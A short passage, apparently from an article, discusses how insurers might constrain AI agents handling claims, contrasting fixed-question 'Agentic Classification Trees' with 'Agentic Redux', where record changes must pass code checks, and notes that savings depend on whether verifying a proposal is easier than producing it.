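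Insurers use agents partly because they can respond to whatever a case turns up, and fixed questions limit some of that flexibility. An Agentic Classification Tree, for example, cannot decide to call the plumber. Agentic Redux restricts agents less. They can investigate however they like, but any change to the records must pass the code's checks. An insurer could also apply the strictest rules only to rejections and let the agent work more freely on the rest of the claim.

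How much time this saves depends on whether checking a proposal is easier than producing it. Sterling gives the example of reported security flaws: a human expert has to verify that each one is real, so automating the other steps may not speed things up. Similarly, code can require evidence of when the leak began, but if the report doesn't include it, someone still has to phone the plumber.
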